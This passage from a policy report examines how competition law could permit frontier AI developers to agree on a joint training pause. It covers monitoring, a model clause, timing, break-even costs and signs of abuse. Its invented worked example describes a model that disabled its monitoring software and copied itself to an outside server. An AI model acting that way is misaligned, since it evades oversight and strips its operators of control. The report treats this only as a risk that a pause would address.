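Good conditions for a pause refer to actions that leave records. An outsider can tell from a company's computer use whether it has started a large training run, and can see whether it has released a model, but cannot check a promise to "prioritise safety" this way. South Africa's Commission has had to look for ways to cope with its monitoring work, so even a well-staffed authority needs conditions that it can check quickly.

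The German ban on continuous supervision would not suit AI. Amodei's pacing proposal, as Holland & Knight describe it, begins with independent evaluators who have ongoing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and training. Such evaluators could also monitor a pause. They would report breaches to the government and tell the other developers only what they needed to know to trust the agreement.

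This separation matters because developers that monitored one another directly would learn much about one another's plans. Abbott recommends independent administrators, aggregated data and strict access controls for other kinds of technical cooperation. The U.S. Senate bill similarly requires companies that receive information under the exemption to have internal controls on its use. A clause could combine the two approaches by requiring all sensitive data to go to the evaluators and barring the developers' sales staff from seeing any of it.

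Every condition should concern the listed danger. O'Keefe warns against using competition law as leverage for other goals, and gives the example of a company that sells guns and butter. When it tries to buy another butter company, the government threatens to block the deal unless it cuts the price of its guns. A minister might similarly permit a pause only if the developers relaxed their limits on military use of their models. The developers would have little choice, and the public might never learn of the bargain.

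Finally, a common safety standard must be a minimum, not a ceiling. In the car-emissions cartel, the carmakers treated the legal standard as a ceiling. The clause should leave each company free to test for longer or release later than the agreement requires.

### How the permission ends and who can appeal

A permission for a pause should last for months. Germany allowed its authorised cartels five years, but AI models change quickly, and safeguards that seem impossible in January may be ready by June. The minister should be able to renew the permission only after new reports, and each developer should have to consent again, as German companies did. The clause itself should expire after a few years, so that parliament has to review the results before keeping it.

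The way a pause ends matters too. If all the developers may resume at the same time, each has a reason to prepare the largest training run it can and start at once, so the pause might only postpone the danger. The agreement could instead let them resume in stages, moving to the next stage only after the evaluators have checked the safeguards from the previous one.

For urgent cases, an agreement could start as soon as the developers notify the authorities but lapse after 30 days unless the minister permits it. This would keep the best feature of the Banks–Schiff bill, its speed, but require the minister's approval for the agreement to continue. The developers would be protected during those 30 days, but they should lose that protection retroactively if they lied in their notice, as was possible under the old German law.

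Developers whose applications fail, competitors and customers should be able to appeal, without the restriction that Germany introduced in 2017. Independent researchers should also be able to take part if they bring relevant evidence, as the retailer Lewis did in South Africa.

A pause should normally stay in force during an appeal, because a dangerous model may spread before the court rules, while developers can restart training if they win. A court should be able to suspend a merger during an appeal, however, because mergers are so hard to undo. Judges will sometimes need to hear technical evidence in private, but the court should publish its ruling and as much of its reasoning as it safely can.

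### Permission that other countries do not recognise

A national clause exempts developers only from national competition law, so the EU could still fine them for a pause that the U.S. government had permitted. In a federal country, the clause must also deal with state law. The U.S. Senate bill does this by using the definition of antitrust laws in the 2015 act on cyber threats. That definition includes state antitrust laws to the extent that they are consistent with federal ones.

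Developers cannot solve the problem by pausing only where they have permission. If they withheld a dangerous model in the United States but sold it in Europe, an attacker could still use it from Europe against Americans. They could instead submit the same evidence to several authorities at once. The minister should have to send both reports to the competition authorities of other countries where the developers sell, and ask whether they object.

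An order to pause may protect developers better under foreign competition law than permission to pause, because EU case law can spare companies penalties if a national law left them no choice. That principle comes from a case about a member state's own law, so developers could not be sure that it would protect them if an American law ordered the pause. Still, this possible protection is another advantage of a binding safety law over an override, and a good reason for countries with large AI markets to agree on such laws.

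The clause should also count benefits to people abroad, which the German minister left out in the bearings case. If each country counted only benefits to its own citizens, a pause that did the world more good than harm might fail the test in every country.

The developers would still have to consider other laws. Holland & Knight list trade secrets, export controls and directors' duties to shareholders among the legal risks of a pacing agreement. A shareholder who loses money because of a lawful pause might sue the directors, and a competition clause would not stop the lawsuit.

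### A model clause

The following wording is an illustration. It covers pauses only, comes from no existing statute and would need adapting to each country's law.

1. The minister may permit frontier developers to agree to delay or limit the training or release of AI models in order to reduce a listed danger.
2. The listed dangers are serious help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and a model that evades its operators' control, if a single incident could kill more than 50 people or cause comparable damage. Only an Act may add to them.
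3. No permission covers prices, wages, hiring, the division of customers, or pressure on anyone outside the agreement. Any frontier developer may join on equal terms.
4. Within 21 days of an application, the competition authority shall report on the harm to competition, and the AI security institute on the danger and the agreement's likely effect on it. Both shall publish their reports, except for dangerous details and business secrets.
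5. The minister shall accept the authority's findings and may give permission only if the institute finds credible evidence of the danger.
6. The developers must show that the agreement will probably reduce the danger overall, that no less restrictive measure would do as much in time, and that the benefit, including to people abroad, outweighs the harm to competition.
7. An independent monitor shall have access to each developer's training records and report any breach to the minister.
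8. In an emergency, the developers may begin when they notify both bodies, but this protection ends after 30 days unless the minister permits the agreement.
9. A permission lasts up to six months, and the minister may renew it only after new reports. It ends when a binding law deals with the same danger.
10. The minister shall publish her reasons and all contacts with the applicants, and notify the competition authorities of other affected countries. Anyone materially affected may appeal within four weeks, and the permission continues during the appeal unless the court suspends it.

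## A worked example of a six-month training pause

The case in this section, including its companies and money figures, is invented. Alder, Birch and Cedar are American frontier developers that sell their models worldwide. In an internal test, Alder's newest model switched off the software monitoring it and copied itself to an outside server. Birch and Cedar found weaker signs of the same behaviour in their own models. The three companies want to agree that for six months none of them will train a model using more than 10²⁷ computing operations, and that an outside body will check their data-centre records. A fourth developer, Dogwood, refuses to join.

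The limit is about twice the computing used to train xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, according to a tentative estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. Each company could lawfully stop on its own. They want an agreement because each expects to lose customers if the other two carry on.

### Where each route stops

The companies could be sued before they signed anything. On 18 September 2026 four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google accepted a pacing proposal by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, on the day he published it (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*), and that a joint slowdown makes paid subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down alone (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI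 and Google made illegal agreement*). In November the judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling does not settle whether an agreement existed. If Alder, Birch and Cedar praised one another's plans to stop on the same afternoon, they would invite a similar claim.

Germany's ministerial authorisation would not cover the pause, because it applies to mergers and the companies are not merging. They could move their training teams into a joint venture, but three frontier developers would probably exceed the EU turnover thresholds, and the German minister could then not authorise it. If they instead set up a shell company only to hold off training for six months, the European Commission would probably treat it as an agreement between rivals rather than a merger, because EU merger rules cover joint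 ventures that are meant to last and run as businesses in their own right.

A British minister could exclude the pause from competition law by order if there were exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy, and a model copying itself to an outside server might well be such a reason. South Africa's Competition Commission could not exempt the pause on safety grounds, but the trade minister might be able to do so by exempting a category of agreements. Each order would protect the developers only under the law of the country that issued it.

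The United States matters most because all three companies are American. A senior official would have to sponsor the pause as a voluntary agreement under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act. In 2009 Congress removed wording that tied these agreements to preparedness programmes and greater production, leaving only "national defense", according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs*. Alder's lawyers would cite that amendment, while their opponents would cite the section's heading, which still mentions expanding production.

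Such a pause might follow rules like the Energy Department's for nuclear fuel companies, *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2025). The participants must be reasonably representative of their industry, which three of the four leading developers probably are. A federal employee attends every meeting, and the companies keep their records for five years. But any company may withdraw by giving written notice, so Cedar could leave in the second month.

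Without a sponsor, the developers might argue that the pause is necessary for joint safety research. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks American law protects agreements that prevent a catastrophe on roughly this basis. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the real laboratories have weakened their position by talking about slowing down instead of shared safety procedures, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. Alder, Birch and Cedar would have the same problem, since their agreement limits training and includes no joint research.

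National permission does not exempt the pause from Article 101 of the EU Treaty, and the pause would probably not meet the article's four conditions for an exception. None of these routes binds Dogwood.

Under the model clause, Alder, Birch and Cedar could notify the authorities and stop training the same day. Alder's failed test would probably count as credible evidence of a listed danger. The harder requirement is to show that nothing less restrictive would work. If Birch and Cedar had found no warning signs, the minister should refuse the joint pause and tell Alder to hold back its own model.

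The clause also gives the minister no deadline for deciding outside an emergency. In an emergency she has nine days, because the competition authority and the AI security institute have 21 days to report and emergency protection ends after 30. A legislature should probably give her two weeks in both cases.

### The day count

Epoch AI keeps an index that combines more than 50 tests of AI models. Seventeen models took the top place between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median model held it for about seven weeks. The last column below divides each delay by seven weeks (49 days).

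| Route | What it could permit | Days before the pause could start | Changes of leading model in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| German ministerial authorisation | Nothing, because there is no merger | About 300 for a merger that qualified | 6 |
| UK exclusion order | The pause, under UK law | Days or weeks, judging by 2020 | 0 or 1 |
| South African block exemption | The pause, under South African law | 4 in the pandemic, probably more without a declared disaster | 0 |
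| US voluntary agreement | The pause, under US law | 97 to 143 | 2 or 3 |
| EU Article 101(3) | Whatever the developers can later defend | 0 | 0 |
| Model clause | The pause, under the adopting country's law | 0 in an emergency, otherwise up to 21 plus the minister's time | 0 or 1 |

The German figure is the sum of five months for the Federal Cartel Office's review, one for the application and four for the minister's decision. The American range comes from the pandemic agreement on medical supplies. That agreement took 143 days counting from the president's delegation of authority, or 97 counting from the first meeting's notice in the Federal Register (2020), the government's official gazette.

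The nuclear fuel agreement took about as long. The Energy Department published its rules on 25 August 2025 and planned the first meeting for 14 October (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Establish New Consortium for Nuclear Fuel Supply Chain*). In November it gave the public a week to comment on a draft (Department of Energy, *DPA Consortium Voluntary Agreement Open for Public Comment*, 2025). The Justice Department's finding that nothing less harmful to competition would work appeared on 19 December, 116 days after the rules (Federal Register, 2025). The finding on the detailed plans appeared on 23 April 2026, 241 days after the rules (Federal Register, 2026).

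The nuclear rules require only ten days' consultation with the antitrust agencies before officials approach companies, and seven days' notice of a meeting. Officials who had prepared the paperwork in advance could probably move much faster than either precedent. At the usual pace, two or three new models would take the lead before the pause began, so the evidence from Alder's test would concern a model that was no longer in front.

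The seven-week figure somewhat overstates how fast the field moves, because Epoch AI counts even a tiny improvement as a change of leader. Its steadier measure is the growth in the best score, which it estimates at about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that rate, a six-month pause would delay roughly 7.5 points of progress. That is close to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, based on the figures in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026).

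The main finding is that Alder, Birch and Cedar could lose most or all of their lead during the pause. The best models that anyone can download trail the leaders by about four months, so if everyone else kept their usual pace, those models would draw level two months before the pause ended. Chinese models would have nearly caught up by the end. According to Epoch AI, they trail American models by seven months on average and have never been less than four months behind. Both groups might progress more slowly during the pause, because some developers learn from the leaders' models. Dogwood is already at the frontier, so it has no gap to close.

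Alder could also stay under the computing limit and still build a more capable model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, scored almost exactly the same on Epoch's index as GPT-5 had eight months earlier. Its training took about a seventh of the computing, by Epoch's estimates, which are rough for GPT-5. The agreement should therefore probably add a test of the dangerous behaviour itself.

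### The break-even calculation

Suppose the competition authority estimates that the pause would cost buyers $10 billion, and the minister accepts that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. To break even, the pause must reduce the probability of catastrophe by the cost divided by the loss:

$10 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points

This assumes that the pause reaches all of the risk. If the three companies account for only 60% of it, the pause achieves 60% of what it would achieve with every developer taking part. It must therefore be strong enough that a universal pause would cut the risk by:

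0.1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.17 percentage points

Whether the pause can do that depends on the probability of a catastrophe, which has no agreed figure. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes very badly at one in four, according to HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*. His estimate covers the whole future and does not define "badly", so the table uses it only as a high starting point. The other inputs are invented. Every row assumes that the pause covers 60% of the risk, costs $10 billion and might avert a $10 trillion loss.

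| Chance of catastrophe | Share of it that a universal pause would remove | Risk added if Dogwood rushes | Net reduction | Value | Worth $10 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1% | None | 0.15 points | $15 billion | Yes |
| 25% | 1% | 0.10 points | 0.05 points | $5 billion | No |
| 5% | 1% | None | 0.03 points | $3 billion | No |
| 5% | 5% | None | 0.15 points | $15 billion | Yes |
| 0.1% | 1% | None | 0.0006 points | $60 million | No |

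In the first row, for example, a universal pause would remove 1% of a 25% risk, or 0.25 percentage points, and 60% of that is 0.15 points. In the second row, the chance of catastrophe is just as high, but the pause fails because Dogwood cuts its safety tests to use its lead. If Dogwood added more than 0.15 points, the pause would make a catastrophe more likely, and no saving to buyers could justify it.

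The second column is probably the hardest to estimate. A delay removes risk only if the developers use it, for example to find out why Alder's model disabled its monitor. If they resume in month seven with the same methods and no new safeguards, the figure is close to zero, however dangerous AI is.

The dollar figures are uncertain too. With a cost of $50 billion, a loss of $1 trillion and a reach of 30%, a universal pause would have to cut the risk by almost 17 percentage points to break even. With $5 billion, $100 trillion and 90%, it would have to cut the risk by less than 0.006 points, a threshold 3,000 times lower. Neither set of figures is absurd. The cost also leaves out losses to some bystanders, including patients who might have benefited from a drug that a delayed model would have helped to find.

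### Who should decide, and for how long

Companies should not decide an answer this sensitive to the estimates, because they could choose the ones that favoured the result they wanted. A court is also badly placed to decide it. *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*, in Tom's Guide, reports that four non-profit groups asked a California state court in November 2026 to stop five leading companies from developing or deploying new models. In their federal suit, the subscribers are in effect asking for the opposite. The state judge will hear mostly about the danger and the federal judge mostly about the cost to customers, and neither has to weigh the danger against the cost.

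The model clause leaves the decision to a minister, who first receives reports from the competition authority and the institute. Both reports should give ranges, one for the cost of the pause and the other for how much of the risk it would address. The minister should publish the figures she relied on, so that others can see what new evidence would change her decision.

Six months may be too long for a first permission even if the full pause passes the test. Suppose the first three months cost buyers $3 billion and cut the risk by 0.08 points, worth $8 billion. The next three cost buyers $7 billion because they have missed more improvements by then. Those months cut the risk by only 0.03 points, worth $3 billion, because downloadable models are catching up. The full pause produces a net gain of $1 billion, but the first three months alone produce a net gain of $5 billion. The minister should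 permit three months and make the developers apply again with evidence of what they have done.

### Signs of misuse

The monitor and the competition authority should look for signs that the developers are using the permission to protect their businesses, though any one sign could have an innocent explanation.

- A developer finishes a very large training run just before the pause begins, or the limit sits just above its newest model and just below a rival's next one. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* warns that a company that helps to set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model clears it.
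- Prices rise or discounts disappear during the pause, although the developers' costs have not gone up.
- The idle computers and engineers move to ordinary product work, and the safety teams get little of either.
- Favoured customers get access to a model that the developers say is too dangerous to release. There can be a good reason, as with an Anthropic consortium whose members used an unreleased model to find security flaws, but the developers should have to explain it.
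- No developer adds a safeguard beyond the agreed minimum. Roger Alford, a former senior antitrust official, thinks that an agreement to hold back safety measures could lead to accusations of fixing quality, Clubic reports.
- The developers lobby for rules that would burden newcomers. Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies seek regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.
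- A developer had a commercial reason to slow down anyway. Bergmayer suggests that companies sometimes hold back before a stock-market listing because they are unsure of investors' support.
- The application to renew relies on the same test as the first one, with no account of what the developers have learned since.

The authority could check most of these signs against price lists, computing records and the dates of training runs. It should also collect this data for the months before the pause, since a price rise in the second month means little if prices were already rising.
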